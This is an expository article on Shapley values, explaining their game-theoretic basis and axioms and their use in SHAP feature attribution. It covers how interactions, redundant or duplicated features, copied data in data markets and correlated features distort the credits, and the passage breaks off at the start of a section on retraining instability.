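# Failures of Shapley values when features interact or are redundant

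## What a Shapley value is and how it is applied to models

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. It comes from cooperative game theory, the study of what groups of players can gain by acting together. The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 in *A value for n-person games*. Economists have used it to divide profits and costs, and since the 2010s machine-learning researchers have used it to state how much each input of a model contributed to a prediction. When a model scores a loan application, for example, a Shapley calculation splits the score among inputs such as the applicant's income and debts. Much of the rule's appeal comes from a theorem that no other rule meets a short list of conditions, each of which looks reasonable for a fair division.

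### Players, coalitions and marginal contributions

A cooperative game consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a value function $v$. A coalition is any subset of $N$, including the empty set and $N$ itself. The value function assigns each coalition $S$ a number $v(S)$, called its worth, and the empty coalition is worth 0 by convention. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, took $v(S)$ to be the amount the members of $S$ can be sure of winning whatever the other players do. He added that giving each coalition a single number assumes something like money that its members can transfer freely among themselves.

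When player $i$ joins coalition $S$, the coalition's worth changes by $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. This change is the player's marginal contribution to $S$, and it usually depends on which players are already in $S$. The lecture notes *The Shapley value* give an example with three players. Each player alone earns nothing, players 1 and 2 together earn 90, players 1 and 3 earn 80, players 2 and 3 earn 70, and all three earn 120. Player 3 therefore contributes 0 when joining first, 80 when joining player 1, and 30 when joining players 1 and 2.

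One could line the players up, let them join one at a time, and pay each of them what they add. The payments would come to exactly 120, but the split would depend on the line-up. Shapley's rule removes that dependence by averaging over every possible line-up:

$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \big[ v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi}) \big]$$

Here $\pi$ runs over all $n!$ orders in which the players could join, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of players who come before $i$ in $\pi$. The three-player game has six orders, and each has its own column below.

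| Order of joining | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 2 | 2, 1, 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 1 | Average (Shapley value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 adds | 0 | 0 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 50 | 45 |
| Player 2 adds | 90 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| Player 3 adds | 30 | 80 | 30 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 35 |

A player's marginal contribution depends on which players came earlier but not on the sequence in which they came, so many of the $n!$ terms repeat. The members of a coalition $S$ can precede player $i$ in $|S|!$ sequences, and the remaining players can follow in $(n-|S|-1)!$ sequences. Collecting equal terms turns the average over orders into a weighted sum over coalitions:

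$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

For player 3 the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 each for player 1 alone and player 2 alone, and 1/3 for the pair, which gives 0 + 80/6 + 70/6 + 30/3 = 35, as in the table. A player is equally likely to arrive first, second or last, so each size of coalition has the same total weight, divided equally among the coalitions of that size. In a game with many players, the empty coalition therefore has as much weight as all the coalitions of any one intermediate size combined.

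### The axioms and the uniqueness result

Averaging over orders may look like one sensible recipe among several. Shapley's 1953 result was that a few conditions on the division already force it. He stated three axioms; later authors usually unpack them into four:

- Efficiency: the players' credits add up to $v(N)$, so that the rule hands out the whole joint result and no more.
- Symmetry: two players who make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them receive the same credit.
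- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.
- Additivity: if one game is the sum of two others, coalition by coalition, then each player's credit in it is the sum of that player's credits in the two.

Theorists find additivity the hardest axiom to defend. Unlike the others, which are about fairness within a single game, it governs how credits combine across games. It is also convenient for models such as random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, because an analyst can compute the credits for each tree and then average them.

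The reason that only one rule satisfies all four becomes visible once one breaks a game into pieces. The pieces are called dividends, after work by the economist John Harsanyi. The dividend of a coalition is the part of its worth that none of its smaller coalitions accounts for:

$$d(S) = v(S) - \sum_{T \subsetneq S} d(T)$$

One computes dividends from the bottom up. A single player's dividend is what that player earns alone. A pair's dividend is what the two earn together beyond the sum of what they earn separately, and so on for larger groups. Unrolling the recursion gives a direct formula with alternating signs:

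$$d(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

In the three-player game above, the single players have dividends of 0, and the pairs have dividends of 90, 80 and 70. The trio has a dividend of −120 because it earns only 120, while the pairs' dividends add up to 240. A negative dividend means that a group earns less than the sum of the dividends of the smaller groups within it.

Now take the simplest possible game, one in which a coalition is worth 1 if it contains every member of some fixed group $T$ and 0 otherwise. Game theorists call this the unanimity game of $T$. Harsanyi proved in 1959, in a result that *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms* (2023) restates, that every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, that there is only one way to write it so, and that the weights are the dividends. The proof in the lecture notes then needs only a few steps. Scale the unanimity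 game of $T$ by its dividend $d(T)$:

1. Players outside $T$ never change the worth of anything, so by the dummy axiom they get 0.
2. Players inside $T$ are interchangeable, so by symmetry they all get the same.
3. By efficiency their credits add up to $d(T)$, so each of them gets $d(T)/|T|$.
4. The original game is the sum of these scaled games, so by additivity a player's credit is the sum of the shares from every group to which the player belongs.

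At no step was there a choice. Any rule that satisfies the four axioms must therefore come out as

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{d(T)}{|T|}$$

and a direct check confirms that the average over orders does satisfy them, so the two formulas describe the same rule. The connection is also intuitive. In a random order, the full dividend of $T$ arrives with whichever member of $T$ comes last, and each member is equally likely to be that one. For player 1 in the example the shares are 90/2 + 80/2 − 120/3 = 45, which agrees with the table.

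This third form of the Shapley value is the most useful for seeing how the rule treats players that depend on each other. The rule splits each group's dividend, positive or negative, equally among the group's members.

### Three games with the same answer

When two players are worth 1 together, what each is worth alone depends on how their contributions combine. If they are fruit pickers who each fill half a basket, each is worth 1/2 alone. If they hold the two different keys that a safe requires, each is worth 0 alone. If the safe needs only one key and each player has a copy, each is worth 1 alone.

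| Game | Each player alone | The pair | Dividend of the pair | Shapley value of each | Loss if one player leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive (fruit pickers) | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both needed (two different keys) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Either enough (two copies of a key) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 | 0 |

In all three games, the two players are interchangeable and there is 1 to share, so symmetry and efficiency are enough to give each player 1/2. But the games differ in what happens when one player leaves. Without one fruit picker, half the fruit is lost. Without one of the two different keys, the safe stays shut, and without one of the two copies, nothing changes.

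The last two games contain an interaction, meaning that some group of two or more players has a non-zero dividend. The game with the copied key also shows redundancy, meaning that a player adds little or nothing once certain others are present. Redundancy appears as a negative dividend. Each key-holder adds 1 when arriving first, and the pair's dividend of −1 offsets the amount that would otherwise be counted twice.

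The Shapley value always pays out exactly the total worth, because it averages what each player adds over every order in which the players could join. Paying each player the loss that their departure would cause doesn't guarantee this when players interact. *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, points out that when every player is essential, each departure loses the whole worth, and there isn't enough to pay that amount to everyone. With the copied key, no single departure causes a loss, so nobody is paid even though the safe is open.

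Real games mix these cases. Shapley analysed a market in which some traders own a left glove and others a right glove, and a pair sells for one dollar. With one left glove and two right gloves, the owner of the left glove gets 2/3 of the dollar and each owner of a right glove gets 1/6. Each left-right pair has a dividend of 1, and the trio has a dividend of −1 because there is still only one pair to sell. Splitting each dividend equally among its members gives the left glove's owner 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 and each of the others 1/2 − 1/3. Either owner of a right glove could leave without reducing the market's total value, and under pure competition the price of a right glove would drop to zero. Shapley still considered the 1/6 reasonable. It reflects some bargaining power, because the owners of right gloves could agree to hold back part of the supply.

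Shapley values summarize a game, and different games can have the same Shapley values. A game with ten players has 1,023 non-empty coalitions, each with its own worth, and the Shapley values reduce those worths to ten numbers.

### From players to features

To apply the rule to a model, we treat the model's features as the players. Features are input variables, such as floor area in a model that predicts apartment prices. For a model $f$ and a particular input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, the rule divides the difference between the prediction $f(x)$ and some starting value among the features. The resulting list of credits, one number for each feature, is called an attribution.

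Molnar's textbook chapter *Shapley Values* gives the example of a model that predicts apartment prices. The model predicts €300,000 for one apartment, while its average prediction over all apartments is €310,000. The apartment has an area of 50 square metres, is on the second floor, has a park nearby and does not allow cats. An attribution might assign +€30,000 to the park, +€10,000 to the area, €0 to the floor and −€50,000 to the cat ban. These values add up to −€10,000, the difference between this prediction and the average, as the efficiency property requires.

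The value $v(S)$ of a coalition of features $S$ should be the model's output when one knows only the features in $S$. But most models need a value for every feature, so the analyst has to decide how to handle absent ones. One option is to train a separate model for each coalition, using only its features. The credits then describe all of these models together, and the number of models to train doubles with each added feature. The more common option is to keep the one trained model and fill in the absent features with substitute values, which can be chosen in three main ways.

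The conditional value function fills in absent features with values typical of cases that share the present ones:

$$v(S) = E\big[ f(X) \mid X_S = x_S \big]$$

Here $X$ is a random case from the data, and $X_S$ contains its values for the features in $S$. If $S$ contains only the floor area, the worth of $S$ is the average prediction for apartments of 50 square metres, given the floors and neighbourhoods such apartments tend to have. Some papers call this version observational or on-manifold, where the manifold is the region of input space in which real data lie.

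The interventional value function fills in absent features without regard to the present ones:

$$v(S) = E\big[ f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \big]$$

The bar marks the features outside $S$. The analyst takes their values from randomly drawn cases and combines them with the present values, as if intervening on the input. Many papers call this version marginal or off-manifold. Some methods take all the absent values from the same case, and others draw each absent feature separately. Molnar's chapter illustrates a single step of the calculation. To see what the cat ban adds to the coalition of park and area, one takes the floor from another apartment drawn at random and predicts the price twice, once with the ban and once with that apartment's cat policy, which in this draw allows cats. The predictions are €310,000 and €320,000, so the ban contributes −€10,000 in this draw. Averaging over many draws gives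 the marginal contribution.

The baseline value function uses one fixed reference input $b$ and takes every absent value from it:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S})$$

The baseline could be an all-black picture for an image, or some standard applicant for a loan applicant. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) compare these versions in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* and show that averaging the baseline version over baselines drawn at random from the data gives the interventional version. The interventional version equals the conditional one when the features are statistically independent, because the present features then carry no information about the absent ones.

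In all three versions, the full coalition is worth $f(x)$. The empty coalition is worth the average prediction in the conditional and interventional versions and $f(b)$ in the baseline version. The original theory assumes the empty coalition is worth 0, which is rarely true here, so one subtracts $v(\varnothing)$ from every coalition's value. The credits then add up to $f(x) - v(\varnothing)$.

How far the versions can part ways is visible in a model small enough to work by hand. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, derive the conditional Shapley values for $f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_1 x_2$, where both features follow a standard normal distribution and have correlation $\rho$. For the first feature the result is

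$$\phi_1 = x_1 + \frac{x_1 x_2}{2} + \frac{\rho}{2}\big(x_1 + x_1^2 - x_2 - x_2^2 - 1\big)$$

and for the second feature the same with the roles exchanged. Take $\rho = 0.5$ and the input $x = (2, 1)$, for which the model outputs 5, and let the baseline be $(0, 0)$.

| Value function | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | Credit of feature 1 | Credit of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
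| Conditional | 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| Interventional | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.75 | 1.75 |
| Baseline | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The conditional row differs most from the others because the features are correlated. When the first feature is 2, the second is 1 on average, which is also its actual value here. Knowing the first feature therefore already brings the expected output to 5, and the second is redundant once the first is present. The interventional version ignores the correlation, so fixing the first feature doesn't change the expected value of the second, and adding the second still changes the expected output considerably. Both rows use the same model, data, input and Shapley formula.

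Researchers have disputed for years which value function is the right one. Il Idrissi and colleagues stress that the axioms constrain how credits are computed from $v$ but leave the choice of $v$ open. A proof that the Shapley value is the unique fair division of a game therefore applies to whichever game the analyst has set up. Symmetry, for instance, gives two features equal credit if they contribute equally to $v$, even if they play different roles inside $f$.

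### From game theory to SHAP

The rule entered data analysis through regression. People who fit a linear regression often want to know which predictors matter most, but the coefficients are a poor guide when the predictors are correlated. *Analysis of regression in game theory approach* (Lipovetsky and Conklin, 2001) treated the predictors as players and defined the worth of a coalition as $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outcome that a regression on those predictors alone can explain. Statisticians had already averaged over orderings of predictors, in some cases without noticing that the result was a Shapley value. All this work assigned credit for a model's fit to an entire data set, so each predictor had one score for all cases.

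Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, introduced the Shapley value as a way to explain single predictions because existing methods failed on redundant features. Those methods changed one feature at a time and checked whether the prediction changed. The paper's counterexample is the logical expression "1 OR 1". If either value is hidden, the result is still certain to be 1, so a method that hides one value at a time assigns no importance to either.

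Štrumbelj and Kononenko addressed this by considering every subset of features. With both values hidden, the chance that the expression equals 1 is 3/4, and with either value known it is 1. So each feature alone is worth 1/4, and the pair is also worth 1/4. This has the same structure as the copied-key game, with smaller values. The pair's dividend is −1/4, and splitting this equally leaves each feature with 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8. Štrumbelj and Kononenko split each interaction equally among the features involved because it would not exist without all of them, then proved that the result is the Shapley value of the game.

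An earlier version of the method retrained the classifier for every subset of features. The 2010 version kept a single classifier and averaged its output over all possible values of the hidden features, weighting each value equally. Because the number of coalitions doubles with every added feature, an exact calculation soon becomes impractical. The 2010 version therefore estimated the Shapley value by drawing random feature orders and random substitute values, then averaging the marginal contributions over the sample.

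SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is the family of methods and the software that made the approach popular. It grew out of *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), which extended the Ljubljana method, and took its present form in Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They observed that six existing methods all produce the same kind of explanation, a constant plus one number for each feature. Three of the six already used Shapley's formula. The others were LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour around one input, and two techniques for neural networks, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation.

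Lundberg and Lee then listed three properties that such an explanation should have. The numbers should add up to the prediction, a feature missing from the input should get zero, and a feature's number should not fall if the model changes so that the feature's marginal contributions rise or stay the same. Only the Shapley value has all three properties. They took this result from a 1985 theorem by the economist H. Peyton Young, which characterised the Shapley value using marginal contributions and without the additivity axiom.

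The paper that introduced SHAP uses the conditional expectation as its value function. This is hard to estimate because each coalition needs its own conditional distribution, so the paper offers two approximations. If one assumes that the features are independent, the conditional value function becomes the interventional one. If one also assumes that the model is linear, it is enough to run the model once with the absent features set to their averages, which is a baseline value function.

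The same paper introduced Kernel SHAP, an estimation method that works for any model. It evaluates the model on a sample of coalitions and fits a weighted linear regression to the results, with one coefficient for each feature. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. The smallest and largest coalitions get the most weight, and mid-sized ones get the least.

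*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) compares what each method is meant to compute with what its algorithm estimates, and the two do not always match. Kernel SHAP starts from the conditional definition, but it samples the absent features independently of the present ones, so its output is interventional. TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for models built from decision trees, has two forms. One approximates the conditional version by counting how many training cases that match the present features reach each leaf of a tree, and the other is interventional. Two analysts can therefore both report "SHAP values" for the same prediction of the same model but have computed Shapley values for different games.

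## Duplicate features and duplicate data

Two analysts who agree on the value function can still set up different games if they choose different players. Data sets often hold the same information twice, such as a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Counting such a pair as one player instead of two changes the credit given to the pair and to other features.

### How a copy shifts the credit of other features

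Kumar and colleagues take a model with two features, A and B, and add a third feature, C, that always equals B. The model's output is the same with or without C for every input that can occur. Under the conditional value function, knowing B, knowing C, and knowing both are equivalent. A's marginal contribution is therefore always either $\Delta(A, \varnothing)$, what A adds to the empty coalition, or $\Delta(A, B)$, what A adds once B's information is present.

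Without C, A comes before B in half of the orders. With C, A comes before both B and C in only a third of them. So the weights change:

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta(A,\varnothing) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta(A,B) \quad \text{without the copy}$$

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{3}\Delta(A,\varnothing) + \tfrac{2}{3}\Delta(A,B) \quad \text{with the copy}$$

Suppose A and B are independent fair coins that show 0 or 1, and the model outputs 1 if both show 1 and 0 otherwise. We want to explain the output for A = B = 1. The expected output is 1/4 if we know neither coin, 1/2 if we know one, and 1 if we know both. A therefore adds 1/4 when it comes first and 1/2 when it comes after B. Each happens in half of the orderings, so A's credit is 3/8, and so is B's. If we add a copy of B as a third feature, A comes first in only a third of the orderings, and its credit rises to 5/12. The credits must still add up to 3/4,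 so B and its copy together get 1/3, less than the 3/8 that B had alone.

If the model outputs 1 when at least one coin shows 1, the shift goes the other way. The expected output starts at 3/4 and reaches 1 as soon as we know that either coin shows 1. A adds 1/4 if it comes first and nothing otherwise, so its credit falls from 1/8 to 1/12.

| Model, explained at A = B = 1 | A, no copy | B, no copy | A, with copy | B and C together |
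|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3/8 | 3/8 | 5/12 | 1/3 |
| A or B | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| A + B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the last row the copy does A no harm. B and C simply split what B had before, with 1/4 each. Dividends explain the difference. Let $d$ be the dividend of A and B, let $m$ be the number of columns that carry B's information, and set the worth of the empty coalition to 0. Then

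$$\phi_A = v(A) + \frac{m}{m+1}\,d, \qquad \phi_B + \text{copies} = v(B) + \frac{d}{m+1}$$

As the number of copies grows, A receives a larger share of the dividend, whether the dividend is positive or negative. If $d$ is zero, neither total depends on $m$, so the distortion requires both redundancy and interaction. An additive model avoids this distortion when A and B are independent. If they are correlated, the conditional value function can produce a non-zero dividend even for an additive model.

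The symmetry axiom requires B and C to receive equal shares because they contribute equally to every coalition, but it doesn't determine how much A should get. The Shapley axioms apply to games with a fixed set of players, and none of them specifies what should happen to the other players' shares when someone adds a duplicate player. The problem comes from the choice of players in the game.

The choice can affect fairness audits. Kumar and colleagues suppose that B is a sensitive feature and C is an innocuous one that matches it perfectly, and point out that two audits of the same function would then give different numbers. In the "A and B" model, the sensitive feature gets a credit of 3/8 if the auditor lists only B, but 1/6 if the auditor lists both B and C.

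One remedy is to treat B and C as a single player, which restores the two-player game and A's credit of 3/8. To credit B and C separately, the analyst can use the Owen value, a variant of the Shapley value that averages only over orders in which the members of a group arrive one directly after another. A then comes before the pair in half of the orders and after it in the other half, so A gets 3/8 again, and B and C get 3/16 each. The analyst has to supply the groups, which is easy for exact copies but much harder for features that merely correlate.

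Another remedy is to switch to the interventional value function. If the trained model uses B but not C, filling in a different value for C doesn't change the output, so C gets 0 and A keeps its 3/8. But the training data can't determine how much a model should rely on each of two identical columns, and retraining may change the split.

### Features that earn credit but add nothing

Partial redundancy raises a related problem when people use Shapley values to select features. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) gives an example with three features in a causal chain, $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to Y$. $X_1$ has variance 1, and each later variable equals the one before it plus independent noise of variance 1. The worth of a coalition is the variance in the outcome $Y$ that its features can explain. $X_1$ alone explains 1, $X_2$ alone explains 2 and $X_3$ alone explains 3. A larger coalition explains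 only as much as its member nearest to $Y$, so all three together explain 3.

The Shapley values are 1/3 for $X_1$, 5/6 for $X_2$ and 11/6 for $X_3$. All three features contain the unit of variance that started in $X_1$, so each gets a third of it. Only $X_2$ and $X_3$ contain the noise that entered at $X_2$, so each gets half of it. Only $X_3$ contains the last unit, so it gets all of it. This seems a reasonable account of which features carry what information, but it is misleading as a guide to feature selection, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ get positive credit although neither adds anything once $X_3$ is known.

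Zheng and Raskutti's remedy, MinShap, takes the minimum of a feature's marginal contributions across all orders instead of the average. $X_1$ and $X_2$ score 0 because each adds nothing in some order, and $X_3$ scores 1 because its smallest contribution is 1. MinShap relies on null monotonicity, which means that if a feature adds nothing to a coalition, it also adds nothing after more features join that coalition. Under this condition, a feature scores 0 exactly when it adds nothing to all the others combined.

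The condition fails for a safe that needs two different keys. Each key adds nothing when it is added first, so both have a minimum of 0, and MinShap would discard both. For statistical prediction, Zheng and Raskutti derive the condition from two assumptions about the causal structure. The outcome must not influence any feature, and every statistical independence in the data must come from that structure rather than from accidental cancellation. The second assumption excludes cases like the two keys, where each feature alone is uninformative.

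### What leave-one-out importance measures

A simpler way to detect redundancy is to leave a feature out, refit the model and measure how much worse the predictions become. Statisticians call this LOCO, for "leave out covariates" or "leave one covariate out". In the chain, LOCO gives 0, 0 and 1, the same as MinShap. Under null monotonicity the two methods always agree on which features are redundant, so any reason to prefer MinShap must come from how they behave with limited data.

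Zheng and Raskutti tested this on four simulated models with 20 features and 3,000 samples each. MinShap selected features more accurately than LOCO and more consistently across simulated data sets. For the model they label linear, the average overlap between selections was 0.98 for MinShap and 0.71 for LOCO, where 1 means identical selections. Running LOCO on many subsamples and keeping the features it chose most often closed most of the gap, but took much longer. With small samples, plain LOCO did better than MinShap. On a data set of 1,599 red wines, MinShap picked the same features in all five rounds of cross-validation and LOCO did not, but the prediction errors differed by less than half a percent.

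Both methods fail when features are exact copies. If B and C are identical, removing only one of them loses no information, so both score 0. Each score is correct for removing that feature alone, but a user who discards every feature with a score of 0 removes both and loses information that the model needs.

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, compare LOCO with the Shapley value in this situation. They measure a coalition's worth by how well its features predict the outcome, which makes the Shapley value a weighted average of LOCO scores over all the smaller models. Suppose the outcome is $\beta X_1$ plus noise, $X_1$ has variance 1, and the data contain $d$ identical columns, including $X_1$. LOCO then gives $X_1$ a score of 0, and its Shapley value is $\beta^2/d$, which is close to 0 when $d$ is large. Verdinelli and Wasserman doubt that the Shapley value solves the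 problem, since a user could conclude from either number that $X_1$ is unimportant. They agree that the Shapley value gives each correlated feature a positive score, which is why some statisticians had recommended it.

Duplication can also inflate a feature's share. Suppose that $X_1$ has no effect, each of the other $d-1$ columns has a coefficient of $\gamma$, and all the columns are again identical. Together they explain a variance of $\gamma^2(d-1)^2$, so symmetry and efficiency give $X_1$ a share of $\gamma^2(d-1)^2/d$. (The paper prints $\gamma^2 d^2$, which exceeds the total variance explained.) With ten columns and $\gamma = 1$, $X_1$ gets a credit of 8.1, even though the true formula doesn't use it.

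Verdinelli and Wasserman prefer LOCO because its score is the increase in prediction error when one drops the feature. They see no comparable interpretation of a Shapley value of 7.2, and no reason to think that a feature with ten times the Shapley value of another is ten times as important. They also question the use of the Shapley axioms outside game theory. Most of the smaller models that enter the average predict badly, so it is unclear why their behaviour should count. When features interact, there is also little reason to expect their importances to add up to a total, as the efficiency axiom requires. That axiom is essential for dividing money, but not for deciding which measurements to keep.

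Verdinelli and Wasserman don't recommend plain LOCO either. Their version divides the score by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. In a linear model this recovers the squared coefficient, however strongly the features correlate, as long as none is an exact copy of another. For an exact copy the calculation becomes 0/0. In such cases they think it's sensible to say that a feature's importance can't be determined from the data, though they call this a matter of opinion. They also suggest computing LOCO for a feature together with its closest correlates and enlarging the group step by step. For B and its copy, the score would jump from 0 to the full loss as soon as both were in the group.

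### Using causal order to break the tie

When two features carry the same information, an analyst may know that one causes the other. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) argues that symmetry is then the wrong requirement, because one might want to give all the credit to the cause. The method drops symmetry, keeps the other axioms, and averages over feature orders with unequal weights. The analyst can favour root causes by using only orders in which known causes come before their effects, or favour immediate causes by reversing this.

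In the chain, each choice leaves a single order. The table compares the results with the earlier measures.

| Measure | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 5/6 | 11/6 | 3 |
| LOCO | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| MinShap | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Asymmetric, causes first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Asymmetric, effects first | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

All of these rows are valid. When causes are added first, each feature gets credit for the variation that entered the chain at that feature. When effects are added first, $X_3$ gets all the credit because the other features add nothing once it is included. LOCO and MinShap measure what $X_3$ adds beyond the other two.

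Frye and colleagues tried the method on a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict several later features. The only causal knowledge they needed was which four features come first.

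The method does not automatically undo the distortion from a copy. Kumar and colleagues write that if B is known to cause its copy C, then C gets zero and A and B keep the credits they would have without it. C does get zero, but A and B do not always keep their credits. Three orders place B before C (ABC, BAC and BCA), and A comes before B in only one of them. If these orders have equal weight, A still gets 5/12 and B gets 1/3 in the "A and B" model, instead of 3/8 each. To restore the original credits, the analyst must also place C after A, although A has no causal connection to C. More broadly, Kumar and colleagues consider it a significant limitation that the results are sensitive to how much the analyst happens to know about causes.

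### Paying for copied data

When Shapley values determine payment, sellers can gain by copying their data. Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018), in *A Marketplace for Data*, design a market in which sellers offer features, buyers pay for improved prediction accuracy, and the market divides the revenue among the sellers. Under the Shapley value, two sellers with identical data get 1/2 each. If one of them registers the same data again under another name, there are three identical players and each gets 1/3. The seller who copied now gets 2/3, although the buyer's predictions are no better.

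This is the same arithmetic that moved A's credit. A seller with $m$ registrations gets $v(B) + d/(m+1)$ in total, where $d$ is the dividend with the other seller. For identical data, $v(B)$ is 1 and $d$ is −1, so a seller with ten registrations gets 10/11 of the revenue. Copying raises a seller's revenue when the sellers' data overlap, but lowers it when their data are worth more together than separately, because $d$ is then positive.

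Data usually overlap, since extra data tend to help less the more one already has. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, study games with such diminishing returns. They call a payment rule replication-robust if a player who splits into several copies never gets more in total than before, and they prove that the Shapley value is not replication-robust. They compare it with the Banzhaf value, which averages a player's marginal contributions over all coalitions with equal weight. Under the Banzhaf value, a player who makes one copy receives the same total as before, and further copies reduce that total.

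Leave-one-out payment is also robust to copying, but only because it pays two identical sellers nothing, whether or not they copy. Agarwal and colleagues call this clearly undesirable, because the data may be very valuable to the buyer. A statistician can use a leave-one-out value of zero to see that either of two identical columns can be dropped, but it is useless for deciding what to pay the people who supplied them.

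Their own rule starts from the Shapley value and reduces each feature's payment according to its similarity to the others:

$$\psi_i = \phi_i \, \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_{j \neq i} \text{similarity}(i, j)\Big)$$

Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows what sellers A and B get from a revenue of 1 if their data are identical and A then registers twice. The table uses $\lambda = 1$, as in Agarwal and colleagues' example.

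| Payment rule | A and B before | A after | B after | Total paid after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.50 each | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.50 each | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley with similarity penalty | 0.18 each | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The penalty removes the incentive to copy, but the market then pays out only 37% of the revenue, even when nobody has copied. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if sellers are anonymous, no rule can both pay out all the revenue and be robust to copying. The market can't tell whether three identical entries come from three honest sellers or from two sellers, one of whom registered twice.

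Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson (2023), in *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets*, also object that a spiteful seller can still use copies to hurt a competitor. In the example, A gives up about half of its own payment and cuts B's by three quarters. Falconer and colleagues trace the incentive to copy to the conditional value function, which credits a feature for information it shares with others. They use the interventional version instead and prove that the resulting payments are robust in markets for regression tasks. Ohrimenko and colleagues (2019), in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*, instead require each participant to bring a prediction task as well as data. Falconer and colleagues consider that requirement a practical obstacle, since not every seller has something to predict.

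### Choosing data by Shapley value

The players can also be individual training examples or whole data sources, an approach introduced in 2019 as Data Shapley. A coalition's worth is usually the accuracy on held-out data of a model trained only on that coalition's data. People often use these values to select training data by keeping the highest-ranked examples, but published results are mixed on whether this beats random selection. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tries to explain why the results differ.

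In one of their examples, three owners hold training data, and the test cases come in equal parts from three sources. In the first scenario, each owner has data from a different source, so any two owners together reach an accuracy of 2/3. In the second, owners 1 and 2 hold the same data, which cover two of the sources, and owner 3's data cover the remaining one. Owners 1 and 2 together reach only 2/3, while either of them with owner 3 reaches 1. Every owner has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both scenarios, so a buyer who can afford two owners' data can't tell from the Shapley values that they should avoid pairing owners 1 and 2 in the second scenario.

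Wang and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Given a list of Shapley values and two subsets of the data, they construct two value functions that both produce those Shapley values. The first subset is at least as good under one function, and the second is better under the other. Without further knowledge of the value function, a test based on Shapley values therefore has no better worst-case guarantee than a coin flip. However, this worst case is taken over arbitrary value functions, and the ones that arise from real training data are not arbitrary.

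They also identify conditions under which selecting data by Shapley value works. If the data divide into good and bad examples, and replacing a bad example with a good one never hurts, then selecting as many examples as there are good ones, highest Shapley values first, finds the best subset of that size. Selection works for every subset size if each example has a fixed weight and a coalition's worth rises with the sum of its members' weights. Duplicates can break this second condition, because what a duplicate adds depends on whether the other copy is already in the coalition.

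The experiments fit this account. Wang and colleagues trained logistic regression models on several data sets after flipping some of the labels. When many labels were wrong, selection by Data Shapley matched or beat the best of 50,000 random subsets of each size. On clean data it did about as well as an average random subset, sometimes slightly worse, and fell far short of the best one. Wang and colleagues suggest checking in advance how closely a fixed-weight formula fits the value function. This takes little extra computation because estimating the Shapley values already produces the necessary data. Selections tended to be good when the fit was close, but varied widely in quality when it was poor. The check was less dependable for comparing data sets from different fields.

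## Correlated features and rankings that change on retraining

An analyst can find and remove exact copies of a feature, but most data sets also contain features that overlap only in part. A model can rely on such features in many different proportions and predict almost equally well. For example, a lender's model might score loan applicants on their income and their debt-to-income ratio, the share of income that goes to repaying debt. Applicants with high incomes tend to have low ratios, so the two features carry much of the same information. If the lender retrains the model with a different random seed, the two features may swap places in the SHAP ranking even though the predictions barely change.

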